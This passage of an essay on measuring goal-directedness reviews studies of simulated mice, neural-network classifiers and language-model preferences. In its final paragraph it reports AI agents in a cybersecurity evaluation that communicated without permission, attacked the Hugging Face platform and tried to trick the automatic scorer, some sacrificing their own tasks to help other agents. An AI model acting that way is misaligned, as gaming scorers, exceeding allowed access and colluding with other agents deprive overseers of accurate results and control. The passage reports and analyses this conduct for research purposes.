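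An example with two mice is a bigger problem for multi-agent simulations. If each mouse's decision depends on the other's, the causal diagram contains a loop, and MEG requires a diagram without loops. A Markov game can avoid the loop by letting both mice act at once, each responding only to what it has already observed. The modeller must then assume something about what each mouse expects of the other, and there are soon too many possibilities to work through. Zhang and colleagues' method is manageable because it assumes the mice predict each other accurately. This supports Rajcic and Søgaard's view that the goals researchers find depend on the framework they use.

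Looking for goals inside the agent might avoid these choices, but Rajcic and Søgaard object that different mechanisms can produce the same goal-directed behaviour, and that a goal may depend partly on the outside world. A mouse may find cheese by looking for something yellow, without representing cheese. They also cite a study in which cells in the brains of mice tracked progress through a task, and take it to suggest that an animal can reach a goal without representing it explicitly.

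In one experiment, researchers trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. This is weak evidence about goals, because the tasks only involved sorting points into groups, and the networks had no environment to act in. It is also hard to identify a task from raw weights, since very different weights can produce the same behaviour.

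Rajcic and Søgaard would rather place agents in realistic simulations and observe features of their behaviour, such as persistence, without first deciding what the agents' goals are. They accept that measures of goal-directedness may still be useful if researchers state their assumptions. In practice, then, they disagree little with MacDermott and colleagues, who follow Dennett in treating goals as tools for prediction and say that their goal-directedness score depends on what one chooses to measure.

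### Do language models have consistent goals?

Researchers can ask a language model what it prefers, which they can't do with a mouse. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) required 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes. The 500 outcomes ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. They asked each question with the options in both orders and combined the answers.

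They then tried to explain each model's choices by giving every outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x):

P(x preferred to y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

In this formula Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. If two outcomes differ by 1 in average utility and each has a variance of 0.25, the model should choose the one with the higher average about 92 per cent of the time. The formula restricts behaviour because two numbers for each outcome have to account for choices across 124,750 possible pairs.

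The formula fitted larger models better. Larger models also gave more decisive answers and seldom preferred x to y, y to z and z to x. Tossing a coin for each answer would produce such a cycle in a quarter of all triples, while the largest models produced one in fewer than 1 per cent. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that language models have value systems "in a meaningful sense". They also changed one model's utilities to match those of a citizens' assembly, and found that its political bias fell even in scenarios outside the training data.

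The results are good evidence that large models rank outcomes consistently, but a consistent ranking isn't by itself a goal. A film critic's star ratings can be consistent without telling us what she will do this evening. The method also hides some inconsistency. A model that always picked whichever option came first would choose each outcome half the time, and the analysis would record it as indifferent. Bin Tareaf found a large effect from swapping the order of two actions, but only tested small models. Mazeika and colleagues found that consistency increases with size, so both results may be right. The forced choice also prevents a model from answering that two outcomes can't be compared, so the method assumes the completeness axiom, which is one of the things in question.

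Short questions about pairs of outcomes can't show whether a model keeps to an assigned goal during a long task. Suppose a simulated Ann has instructions to preserve the patch, and after 200 days she starts taking three berries. Her goal may have drifted, but she may also have lost track of her instructions or come to believe that the patch can now survive. A researcher could put a new agent with the same instructions in the same patch on day 201. If the new agent also took three berries, we wouldn't need the long run to explain Ann's behaviour. If it took one, something in her history must have made the difference, and the researcher could remove parts of her memory to find out what.

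Agents may also depart from their task because they can't do it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined about 1,200 AI agents that had communicated without permission during a cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI. Each agent's task was to break into a program through one specified flaw, which in many cases was impossible. The investigators, who came from Redwood Research and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, inferred the agents' motives from about 1,300 transcripts of their actions and written reasoning, and from more than 70,000 messages and files. When many of these agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, their main motive seemed to be to learn how to trick the automatic scorer, rather than to find legitimate solutions. An agent that aims to solve its task and one that aims to get a passing score usually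 behave the same way, but an impossible task makes it possible to tell them apart, as the new patch did for Ann's two possible goals. Even the goal of getting a passing score doesn't fit every agent, because some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. The investigators relied heavily on other AI agents to read the transcripts, and these made errors that went unnoticed for some time. They also had no access to the main model involved, so they couldn't test their explanation by putting the model in a new situation.
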